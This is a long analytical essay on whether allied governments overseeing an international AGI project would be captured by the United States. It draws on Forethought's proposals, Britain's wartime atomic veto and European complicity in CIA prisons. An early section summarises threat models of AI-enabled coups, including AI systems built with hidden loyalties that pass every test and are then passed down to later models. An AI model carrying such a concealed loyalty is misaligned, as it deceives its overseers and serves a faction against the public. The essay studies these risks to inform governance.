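# Capture and co-optation of foreign overseers by the state they are meant to check

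## What would allied overseers of an American AI project do, and when are they captured?

Allied oversight of AI is the idea that the United States should build its most advanced AI systems with friendly governments that hold formal powers over the work. Those governments would vote on how to train and release the systems, have the right to inspect the work, and perhaps hold keys needed to run the systems. Supporters want to share costs and profits, and to stop any faction in the United States, including a president, from using the project to seize power. No such project exists. Whether it would work depends on how the partners would behave once they joined, and many of the likely partners rely on the United States for their defence.

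An overseer is a foreign government, body or official with a formal right to approve, inspect or stop what another state (the overseen state) does. In the AI proposals, the overseen state is the United States. Misuse means using the project's AI to seize or entrench power unlawfully, at home or abroad. The proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do.

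### Why AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

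AI could replace soldiers and officials, and the government would then no longer need their consent. Someone would have to decide whose orders the AI systems follow. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. Designers would have to decide what a system does when the president's order conflicts with the law, and in a war or an emergency they might have little time to do so. Partial automation could be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

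Whoever trains an AI system might also hide its loyalty, building it to pass every test and serve one person later. If AI systems already do most of the research inside a company, its chief executive could tell one generation of them to plant the loyalty in the next, and it could be passed on until the armed forces buy the descendants, with no human staff left to notice. A small group might not even need loyal AI systems in other people's institutions if it alone had access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. An elected leader with that advantage could use conventional means such as finely targeted campaigns, selective prosecutions and legal loopholes, until the legislature was too weak to resist being dissolved.

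All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and the two kinds of disloyalty also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater when a single project leads the field, because no outsider then has the skill to audit its systems and every ministry buys from the same supplier. It advises against centralising AI development unless other risks require it. If a government centralises anyway, Forethought wants oversight by legislatures and courts, and "ideally by allied nations". It cites the Quebec Agreement, the wartime bargain between Britain and the United States over the atomic bomb, as a model for sharing decisions between countries.

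Foreign overseers are attractive because a president can dismiss an American official or pressure a senator of the same party, but cannot dismiss the Dutch prime minister. Allied officials could also, in principle, address each of the dangers. If they had a vote on the AI's written rules, they could reject a clause that puts one leader's orders above the law. If they had access to training data and code, they could look for hidden loyalties. If they had the same strategic AI as the White House, nobody there would have exclusive use of it.

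### What the partners would be allowed to do

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, turned this into a concrete scheme in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Its working name, "Intelsat for AGI", refers to the organisation that several countries founded to own the global satellite communications system. Forethought had already examined Intelsat as a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

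The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share secret intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are home to essential parts of the AI chip supply chain. Members would invest in the project, take a share of its profits, and agree not to train models with more than a set amount of computing power without the project's approval.

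Countries would get votes according to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, or a little under 2 percent each on average. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, chiefly those that refrain from training frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could buy equity for a share of the profits but would get no vote.

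Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. These include the choice of company to build the AI, the date of a model's release, changes to the treaty, and limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Under Forethought's draft treaty, these limits should, for example, keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. That draft, printed as an appendix, requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the count of founding members. This is a large omission because the count is the only part of the rule in which American equity carries no extra weight.

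The project would also place half of its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the engineering allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill intends these safeguards to protect against an American government that takes over the data centres once AGI exists.

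MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, does not plan to continue the research, and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, so it would be unfair to judge the scheme as a finished treaty. Its reasoning is clearer than its details. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs things day to day. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it also means that much would depend on who decides whether a given request is major.

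In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and technology companies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield considers decision by consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either gridlock or a result the US government voted against. Belfield thinks it more likely that Washington would decide, after notifying and consulting the allies. The allies would keep "voice" and "exit", meaning they could complain or leave. Belfield still ranks such a project as less prone to misuse than a private or purely American one, since several governments would have to see and discuss the evidence, and a project that lost their support would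 lose their money and chips. However, Belfield also doubts that East Asian allies could credibly set up a rival project, because they rely on the United States for defence against China. That reliance would also weaken a threat to leave. A government with only voice and exit is not strictly an overseer, because it has no formal right to stop anything.

### Why a coalition might be safer than one democracy

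MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them. Forethought's note gives two reasons. Each country would fear losing power to the others, so it would insist on checks when the members draw up the rules. Also, few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

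Suppose, purely for illustration, that one democratic leader in ten would like to rule without limits. A project under a single leader then carries a 10 percent risk. In a group of nine with equal votes, the median member decides, and that member would share the ambition only if at least five of the nine did. If their inclinations are independent, the chance of that is about 0.09 percent.

In a February 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the arrival of advanced AI, but five are unlikely all to do so, and those that remain democratic can push back. The member countries would also share an interest in training the AI to refuse to help with a self-coup, in which an elected leader overthrows the constitutional order. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves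 itself fast enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a world government in all but name. An autocrat in charge of it would then rule far more than the United States. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a project.

MacAskill concedes "a huge tension" in the plan, since a project with no competitors concentrates power by design. MacAskill is confident only that a coalition would be better than a project run by the United States alone, and told 80,000 Hours that it is unclear whether a coalition would be better than regulated private development.

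One can also accept both of MacAskill's reasons and still doubt the check. The median argument works best with equal votes, and under the proposed rules the median vote on ordinary decisions is American. The tiny probability above assumes that members are independent, which fails if one cause, such as a war or an economic collapse, affects many of them at once. The larger problem is that the argument concerns what leaders want for themselves. A prime minister with no wish to be an autocrat at home may still let an American president become one if objecting would mean losing American protection. Fear of losing power could have the same effect, by leading a weak member to seek the strongest member's favour when it should be demanding stricter rules.

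### Capture and co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick described this problem within a single country in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold power in the American South. To survive among suspicious local interests, the agency brought farm organisations and agricultural colleges into its work. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The outsiders may get real influence in return, as the farm interests did over the agency's agricultural programme, or they may only share responsibility for what the organisation does. Either could happen to foreign members of an AI project's board.

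George Stigler brought the idea of capture into economics with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Firms have much at stake in each rule and can reward politicians with votes and money, while the public has little at stake in any one rule and seldom notices it.

Later scholars found this too sweeping. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss defined capture more narrowly, as regulation consistently or repeatedly moving away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (reproduced in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). They complain that most people who allege capture never establish causation. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, since an agency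 can give way on some questions and hold firm on others.

The definition needs some changes to fit a foreign overseer. Repetition matters less, because one approval at the wrong moment could be enough for a coup. Intent also matters less, because a government that depends on American troops may defer without anyone in Washington asking it to. To determine what counts as the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking at the purposes that legislators wrote into the statute, and a treaty can serve the same function between states. Capture, then, is the condition in which an overseer's decisions serve the overseen state instead of the purpose of the oversight. Co-optation can cause capture by giving an overseer benefits, status or a place inside the project so that it stops objecting. Threats can also cause it, as can fear without any threat.

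### Telling capture from agreement and from weakness

The useful test of capture is whether an allied overseer would have made the same decision if it did not depend on the United States. Approving an American request does not by itself show capture, because the ally may simply agree with it.

Suppose Washington asks the founding members to let federal police use a new model, on terms that put the president's orders above the model's own legal checks, and South Korea votes yes. If its officials studied the request and would have approved the same terms for a country with no hold over them, they agreed honestly, though perhaps wrongly. If they would have refused had there been no American forces in their country, American leverage has captured the vote. If South Korea instead votes no and the United States goes ahead anyway, or if nobody shows the Korean officials the terms, the officials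 are weak rather than captured, because they were willing to act as a check but lacked the means.

The difference between weakness and capture matters because the remedies differ. Better information and a stronger veto help a weak overseer but do very little for a captured one, since a kill switch is no use to a government that is afraid to press it. Real cases will be mixed. An ally may stay quiet both because it expects Washington to overrule it, which is weakness, and because it expects punishment for speaking up, which is capture. Its own ministers may not know which reason weighed more.

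Nobody can rerun a vote with the dependence removed, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Governments that rely on the United States to different degrees sometimes judge the same request. A government's reliance may rise or fall over time while the kind of request stays the same. It may also have judged similar conduct by another state that had nothing to offer it. In each comparison, something else may have changed too. The test is also ambiguous, because it could be about how officials would vote if the dependence ended tomorrow or how they would vote if it had never existed. After decades of alliance, officials may sincerely see American interests as their own and would keep approving American requests for years after the dependence ended, though they might have thought differently had it never existed. The second version of the test is a better guide to whether an overseer will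 protect anyone, but it is much harder to apply.

Silence from overseers is even harder to interpret. American officials might consider twenty uses of the AI in a year, four of them abusive. If they expect the partners to refuse those four, they drop them and submit sixteen, all of which the partners approve. If they know the partners will approve anything, they submit all twenty and get approval for each. They might also submit the sixteen and carry out the other four in secret. In every case the record shows unanimous consent and no vetoes, although oversight prevented all four abuses in the first case and none in the others. Similarly, an inspector who never asks for the training logs may have no grounds for suspicion, or may have learned that such requests are unwelcome. Approval rates are therefore weak evidence of whether oversight works. Better evidence comes from drafts that officials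 withdrew or rewrote after private talks, minutes of internal meetings, and the rare occasions when an overseer refused and the overseen state had to respond.

Four channels could lead allied governments to approve misuse or ignore it. The first and plainest is protection, since a government that counts on American forces against China or Russia has reason not to anger the president who commands them. The second is shared gains, because a member that receives profits, chips and AI services from the project loses them if it halts the work. The third is elite ties, which influence individuals such as a minister, general or adviser whose career, friends or later employment are in Washington. The fourth is an illiberal turn in the partner country, where leaders begin to dismantle checks on their own power and come to see an American power grab as a precedent or a source of tools they want. Such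 a government might approve misuse without any American pressure. Its consent would count as honest agreement by the test above, but the people the veto was supposed to protect would be no better off.

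## How did Britain use its veto over the atomic bomb?

Britain held a written veto over American use of the atomic bomb from August 1943 to January 1948. This is probably the closest precedent for the AI proposals, because a junior partner that relied on the United States for its security had the right to stop it from using the most powerful technology of the time. Washington asked for British consent once, in 1945, and received it. Britain gave up the veto in talks held while Congress was preparing to vote on aid to Europe.

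### The bargain at Quebec

Churchill approved a British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, in August 1941, out of fear that German scientists were working on a bomb. As the historian Kevin Ruane recounts in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, the American Manhattan Project overtook it soon after the United States entered the war. Two years later the two governments merged their efforts, with Britain as the junior partner.

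Roosevelt and Churchill's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed their two governments never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and to tell nobody else about the work unless both agreed. Because the United States was paying for most of the plants, the American president would decide what share Britain got of any commercial benefits after the war. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree on the programme of work, divide scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

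Each country formally had a veto over the other, but only the United States was building bombs, so in practice the veto was Britain's. The agreement does not specify how a government should give its consent, who within the government should decide, or whether the promise would bind the signers' successors.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second secret paper at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. In it they rejected the idea of an international agreement on the bomb's "control and use". They wrote that the bomb might perhaps be used on Japan "after mature consideration", with a warning that the bombardment would continue until the Japanese surrendered. They also promised full collaboration after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died in April 1945 without telling his officials about the paper. The officials had no authenticated copy, so Churchill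 sent them a photograph of the British one, under the covering note *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### The consent of July 1945

The political scientist Jacques Hymans reconstructed the British decision from the archives in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009). On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know its views on using the bomb. Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who also ran the British side of the project, asked Churchill for comments on 2 May. Churchill replied on 21 May. Anderson drafted orders for Wilson the same day, and Churchill returned them with small changes on 18 June. When Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, Churchill initialled the note on 1 July according to Hymans, or 2 July according to Ruane. In these exchanges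 Churchill and Anderson discussed the proper form for British consent, but not whether to give it.

The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July, with Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, in the chair. Its joint secretaries, Bundy and Makins (1945), recorded in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* that Wilson announced Britain's agreement to the use of the weapon against Japan, and that the committee took note. The entry mentions no target, date, number of bombs or conditions. Hymans calls it blanket consent, which covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further targets the Americans might have wanted. Stimson then discussed what Truman should tell Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference, assuming that the bomb would probably be used within weeks.

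Britain had little left to influence by then. British officials had grown uneasy in the spring because Washington was not consulting them, but Churchill preferred to trust the Americans. According to Ruane, the officials learned through a back channel that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Truman. By June the Americans had chosen the first target on their own. Ruane describes their eventual request for consent as more a courtesy than an acknowledgement of an obligation. But the Americans did ask, and they recorded the answer in the committee the agreement had created, so they cannot have thought the clause had lost all force.

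### Who knew, and who had doubts

Most of the people who might have objected did not know about the bomb. Churchill repeatedly refused to brief the full cabinet, the ministers for the armed services or the Chiefs of Staff. When Anderson asked him in March 1944 to tell more people, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" After a single briefing in February 1945, the king's private secretary knew more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister during the Potsdam conference, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb. On 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, Attlee (1945) thanked Truman for a letter about the new weapon.

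Several of the people who knew about the bomb were worried. Anderson had done postgraduate research on the chemistry of uranium and understood early how different this weapon was. In March 1944 he told Churchill that the world would have either international control of atomic energy or an arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed briefing ministers and military chiefs, setting up a committee to study international control, and approaching Moscow soon. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, supported him. Churchill turned the proposal down, and did so again in April.

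Anderson and his colleagues then tried to reach Churchill through Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, whom British intelligence had smuggled out of Europe. Churchill gave Bohr and Cherwell half an hour in May 1944 and refused to listen. "He scolded us like two schoolboys," Bohr said afterwards. Anderson's group also helped Bohr get a meeting with Roosevelt in August, and Bohr came away thinking the president was sympathetic. Three weeks later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected international control and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. After that, Anderson's group stopped promoting Bohr. In July 1945 Anderson arranged to keep him in London until the Americans had used the bomb.

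The doubts continued into the last months of the war. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, raised with Stimson, on his own initiative, the possibility of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. By March 1945 Cherwell thought Britain could no longer intervene in the American debate, but he expected the Americans to propose some form of control before they used the weapon. Hymans does not show that Anderson, Halifax or Cherwell asked Churchill to refuse consent. They objected to springing the bomb on the world without warning or prior diplomacy, particularly with the Soviet Union.

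### Why Britain agreed

John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, the official historians who wrote the standard British accounts in the 1950s and 1960s, thought Britain was too weak to refuse. American forces dominated the war against Japan, and British leaders understood that their opinion would make little difference. They also hoped that consenting readily would encourage Washington to continue the atomic partnership after the war. The unilateral choice of target and Cherwell's remark that Britain could no longer intervene both fit this explanation.

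Hymans has two good objections. Ehrman took the silence of the Chiefs of Staff as deference to the Americans, but Churchill had not told them enough to form an opinion. Churchill also did not act as if he thought Britain had no say in the Pacific. On 18 July, already knowing that the first test had succeeded, he urged Truman to soften the demand that Japan surrender unconditionally, which was a central question of American strategy. Truman refused. Ehrman and Gowing may therefore have been wrong about what Churchill believed but right about how much influence Britain had.

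The historians Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argue that Churchill wanted the bomb used and saw it early on as a way to deter or threaten the Soviet Union after the war. At Potsdam he did speak of being able to "blot out Moscow". British diplomacy also stressed the bomb's wartime use, because Britain's best argument for a place in the project was that the war required collaboration.

The timing is evidence against the claim that Churchill approved the bomb's use to impress Stalin. He became excited about the bomb's power over Stalin after reading the full report of the test on 22 July, about three weeks after he had approved using the weapon. In the spring he had been furious with Truman for putting off the Potsdam meeting until after the test, a delay he should have welcomed if he was relying on the bomb to impress Stalin. A draft letter from March 1945 mentions a possible "show-down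 with Russia", but Churchill removed its most important claims about the bomb's value before sending it.

Hymans's own explanation is that Churchill shut out the officials who would have pressed for conditions. Churchill's great ambition was a permanent union of the British and American peoples, eventually with common citizenship. He valued the joint project as a step towards that union and still thought of the bomb as a larger explosive. He told Cherwell in May 1944 that Britain's association with the United States must be permanent and that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

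This explains the treatment of Anderson and Bohr better than the other two accounts do. But Hymans concedes that very little solid evidence supports any reading of Churchill's motives before Potsdam, and part of the argument rests on how slowly Churchill answered his letters. He might have taken weeks to reply because he did not grasp the bomb's importance, but also because he thought the answer was obvious or was busy with the German surrender and a general election.

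A simpler reply is that Britain agreed on the merits. It was at war with Japan and expected its own soldiers to die in an invasion. Ruane writes that Churchill approved the American plans willingly and without hesitation. Churchill told Parliament afterwards that the bombs had saved a million American and a quarter of a million British lives. Ruane considers these figures guesswork, but Churchill had spent months looking for ways to shorten the war. He had asked Roosevelt in February to ease the surrender terms, and had worked to bring the Soviet Union into the war against Japan. Churchill did not need American pressure to accept a weapon that might end the fighting. Britain had also started its own bomb project before the United States entered the war. If Britain had finished the weapon alone, with no ally to please, Churchill would probably have used it.

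Whether this was capture also depends on what the veto was for. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, recorded one explanation in *Memorandum of Conversation*, written in November 1947. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, had told two senators that the clause came partly from a British fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. On this account, the British wanted the veto for their own safety, not to protect the people of an enemy country. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan could not retaliate against London, so approving the bomb's use on Japan did not defeat that purpose.

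How much capture there was depends on which historians are right. If Ehrman and Gowing are right, Britain was mainly weak, but it was captured to the extent that it consented in order to secure atomic cooperation after the war. If Sherwin and Bernstein are right, it depends on why Churchill wanted the bomb used. Pressing for its use to keep the Americans committed to the partnership would be capture, but wanting it for Britain's own contest with Stalin would be agreement, even if self-interested. Hymans's account is the clearest case of capture, because in it Churchill's attachment to the United States led him to suppress scrutiny without any American asking him to.

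Churchill agreed with using the bomb, and Britain would probably have consented even if it had owed the United States nothing. Its dependence probably kept it from first asking for a warning to Japan or talks with Moscow, which its best-informed officials wanted. It is less clear that such conditions would have changed anything. Hymans finds it hard to imagine a British veto stopping a determined American government, and argues only that an early effort in 1944, when American thinking was still unsettled, might have had some influence.

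Secrecy made this worse. The agreement gave Britain the veto, but Churchill controlled the information, so in effect he alone held it. The same could happen with the kill switches that MacAskill's plan would give to national leaders. Churchill was less sure later. At a private lunch in 1946, he said that God might ask him why he had used the bomb, and that he would ask in return why God had released such knowledge in the middle of a furious war. Anderson, who was at the table, told him that he could not accuse his judges.

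### How Britain lost the veto

After the war both governments wanted a new agreement. Britain had reason to dislike the clause in the Quebec Agreement that let the American president decide its commercial rights. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that by December the committee was planning a document to replace the Quebec Agreement completely.

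The negotiations stalled over sharing information. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, described the quarrel in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain announced that it would build reactors to produce plutonium, and American officials did not want to help build them in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told Attlee that the promised cooperation covered only basic science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) then strictly limited what American officials could share. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate over raw materials, which benefited them, but were much less willing to do so when Britain would benefit.

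Those raw materials were Britain's main source of leverage. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries divided new uranium ore equally. Britain could not yet use its half, and by late 1947 it had stockpiled about 3,200 tons while the American programme was running short. But Britain was also in a financial crisis, and Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe's recovery.

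At a meeting in September 1947, American cabinet members at first agreed not to link aid to uranium, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947). George Kennan, the department's head of policy planning, warned that the United States would face the most severe criticism if it became known that it was trading relief for atomic materials. Forrestal asked whether the country was still bound by the wartime agreement. A State Department official replied that the United States admitted the agreements were valid but had never taken a firm position on whether they still applied.

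Congress took a harder line. Forrestal's memorandum describes a meeting that November with Lovett and two Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who had both learned of the veto and wanted it gone. Lovett set out three aims for talks with Britain: to scrap the veto and remove any other embarrassing arrangements from the record, to move most of the British uranium to Canada, and to look for more ore. Vandenberg approved. According to a note Forrestal's office added on 17 November, he also said he would be "constrained to propose conditions in the long-term aid to England" if Lovett did not achieve these aims.

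How much of this threat reached London is harder to establish. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record Lovett himself arguing on 24 November against making European aid conditional on uranium. He said no British government could give up such an important asset for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis. He also warned that if the talks failed, Congress would probably write uranium clauses into the aid legislation.

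The British heard a softer version of Vandenberg's threat. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, Douglas (1947) reported stressing to Roger Makins, one of the British negotiators, how important it was to keep the matter out of congressional debate. On 10 December Lovett told the British delegation that Washington had brought the talks forward for this reason, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). These American records do not show anyone repeating the threat itself to the British, but experienced diplomats would have understood it anyway. An administration can apply considerable pressure by saying, truthfully, that it does not want to link two subjects but that its legislature might.

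On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a "modus vivendi", an informal working arrangement recorded as a minute of the committee. The text, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, cancels all atomic agreements between them except four that it lists, and the Quebec Agreement is not among them. This ended Britain's veto, though no clause mentions using the bomb. Two weeks later, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948), Lovett told Congress that an arrangement of this kind did not need the Senate's approval.

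Britain made large concessions on uranium. The United States would receive all the ore from the Belgian Congo, the main source, for two years, and could draw on the British stockpile if it ran short. The arrangement put Britain's needs through 1949 at 2,030 tons, including reserves. In return, Britain was freed from the commercial clause, kept two seats on the committee, and could exchange information with the United States in nine areas as far as American law allowed. The arrangement also removed Vandenberg's reason for putting conditions on aid. The British ambassador spoke of "a new and hopeful chapter", while Lovett told Congress that the exchange of information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson later confirmed that the United States consistently got most of the available ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

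Lovett's account suggests that the British resisted giving up the stockpile, and he described no comparable fight over the veto, though he had an interest in making the deal sound like a triumph. The British arrived with cabinet orders not to ship a single pound of the stockpile, and gave way only after returning to London halfway through the talks. Lovett credited the Canadians, who sat on the British side of the table, with quietly supporting the American case in London.

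The British may have thought the veto was already worthless, since the Americans had chosen their target without them in 1945 and doubted two years later that the agreement still applied. The veto also had no public defenders, because the public did not know about it. Hansard (1945) records that in October 1945 a member of Parliament asked Attlee to publish the Quebec terms so that Parliament could decide whether to ratify them. The government published the agreement in 1954, according to UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), six years after the veto ended.

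Britain's surrender of the veto looks more like capture than its consent in 1945 does. If Lovett was right that Britain feared reprisals after an American atomic attack in Europe, the veto was becoming more relevant in 1947, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. A government that did not need American money or technical knowledge would have had little reason to give up the veto, even if it doubted that the Americans would respect it. The Quebec Agreement did not prevent Britain from bargaining the veto away, and a treaty for an AI project would have to deal with the same weakness.

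### The assurance that Truman would not write down

Britain had cause to regret losing the veto less than three years later, during the Korean War. At a press conference on 30 November 1950, Truman gave the impression that he was considering using the atomic bomb in China, and Attlee flew to Washington. A position paper for the American side predicted that the British would insist on being consulted before any use of the bomb, and probably on having to agree to it, and that they were probably strongly opposed to using it in China. It advised Truman to stress his wish to keep in step with Britain but to avoid any commitment that restricted the United States.

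Truman went further on 7 December. Philip Jessup, an American ambassador who was taking notes, wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) that the president called the two governments partners in the matter and said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing down a man's word would not make it any better if it was no good, and Attlee thanked him.

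This promise to consult was much weaker than a promise to obtain consent, and it lasted about a day. On 8 December Truman briefly left the talks to settle the wording of the public statement with his advisers. Lovett reminded them how angry Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had been about the Quebec Agreement. Arneson drafted two sentences, which the British accepted. In them Truman said he hoped the bomb would never be needed and wanted to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

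There is little sign that Attlee was captured in 1950. He crossed the Atlantic to object to American plans, but he was in a weak position because he no longer had a right to be asked for consent. Churchill had held that right but had not wanted to refuse.

The American officials also tried to remove Truman's first statement from the record. The British had included it in their minutes, and when the two sides compared versions, the Americans argued that it should come out because the president had since corrected himself. The British kept the passage in their own files but deleted it from the copy they gave to Washington. Jessup left it out of the official American account and wrote it up separately, in a single copy for the secretary of state's office.

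## Does relying on American protection lead governments to accept abuses?

Governments that count on the United States for their defence have sometimes helped it do things they knew or suspected were unlawful, and have kept quiet about it for years. They have also refused to help, most recently over American strikes on suspected drug boats and on Iran. These refusals mostly kept the allies out of the operations without stopping them, whereas a veto over an AI project is supposed to stop the action being vetoed.

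### Why a protected state keeps quiet

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions: abandonment, when a partner fails to honour its promise of help, and entrapment, when a partner drags the ally into a conflict it does not want. Supporting the partner makes abandonment less likely but may encourage the partner to take more risks, while holding back restrains the partner but may drive it away. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out that weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment because they depend more on the alliance.

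Snyder noted that the European members of NATO relied on the United States directly for their own defence, while the United States relied on them only indirectly, to help contain Soviet power. A European government could therefore lose its protection in a serious quarrel, while the United States would lose support that was useful but that it could survive without.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that objecting to an American operation will lose it American help in a later war, and that losing this help would be a hundred times worse than letting the operation go ahead. The expected loss from objecting is then twice the expected benefit, even if the objection is certain to succeed. If the objection has only a one in four chance of succeeding, the expected loss is eight times the expected benefit. The government can work this out even if American officials say nothing.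 Drawing on earlier research, Terman and Voeten (2017) make the same point in *The relational politics of shame*. States anticipate how a valued partner might react, so the partner need not promise or threaten anything.

The size of the effect depends on whether the ally believes it could be abandoned. Snyder thought the dilemma was weak in the NATO of 1984 because the United States could hardly leave Western Europe to the Soviet Union, and he gave this as a major reason the allies kept quarrelling. He also observed that a vague commitment gives the protector more bargaining power than a firm one. American commitments have become vaguer. When several allies turned down requests for help against Iran in March 2026, the Trump administration cast doubt on NATO's mutual defence clause, according to Middle East Eye's *Go take your oil* (2026). Snyder's reason for expecting open disagreement is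 therefore weaker now than during the Cold War.

### European help for the CIA's secret prisons

Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The US Senate's intelligence committee, in the published summary of its *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), counted at least 119 prisoners, of whom at least 39 went through what the CIA called enhanced interrogation. The agency wanted prisons outside the United States, and several European governments supplied them or helped in other ways. These governments had no vote on the programme, but each controlled its own territory and could have refused. The AI partners would be in a similar position with the data centres on their soil.

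Poland let the CIA run a prison at Stare Kiejkuty, an intelligence training base, from December 2002 to September 2003. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, then Poland's president, admitted in 2014 that he had agreed to the site, but said he had not known that the Americans tortured people there. Polish officials had asked the CIA to sign a memorandum on each side's responsibilities, but the agency refused.

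The Senate summary hides the names of the host countries, but one account in it matches Poland. A few months after the first prisoners arrived, the host government refused to take more, which is good evidence that it had doubts. It changed its mind only after the American ambassador intervened with its leaders. The following month the CIA paid the country millions of dollars, and its officials became flexible about how many prisoners could come and how long the site could stay open.

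Romania hosted an American prison from September 2003 to November 2005. Ion Iliescu, its president until the end of 2004, told *Der Spiegel* in 2015 that he had approved an American request for a site as a gesture of goodwill before Romania joined NATO. He left the details to his security adviser, Ioan Talpeş, and said Romania did not interfere with what the Americans did there. This is close to a pure case of Snyder's mechanism, since the government wanted protection and offered a site without asking what it was for.

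Lithuania hosted a CIA prison from February 2005 to March 2006, and its intelligence service seems to have acted without approval from the country's political leaders. A parliamentary inquiry in 2009 found that the State Security Department had helped the CIA prepare two sites, and that its leaders had not told the country's top officials what the cooperation was for. Rolandas Paksas, a former president, testified that the head of the department had asked him in 2003 about bringing terrorism suspects into the country and that he had refused. The prison opened after he left office. The Senate committee also says the CIA offered millions of dollars to "show appreciation" to a host whose details match Lithuania's.

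Italy and North Macedonia helped with individual abductions. In February 2003, CIA officers seized Abu Omar, an Egyptian cleric, on a street in Milan and flew him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. The European Court of Human Rights later concluded that the Italian authorities had known about the operation. On 31 December 2003, North Macedonian border police detained Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen they mistook for a terrorist suspect. The security service held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then gave him to the CIA, whose officers beat him at the airport and took him to a prison in Afghanistan. Hari Kostov, the interior minister at the time, later confirmed to the court in writing that his officials had held el-Masri at the Americans' request. No payment to either country has come to light.

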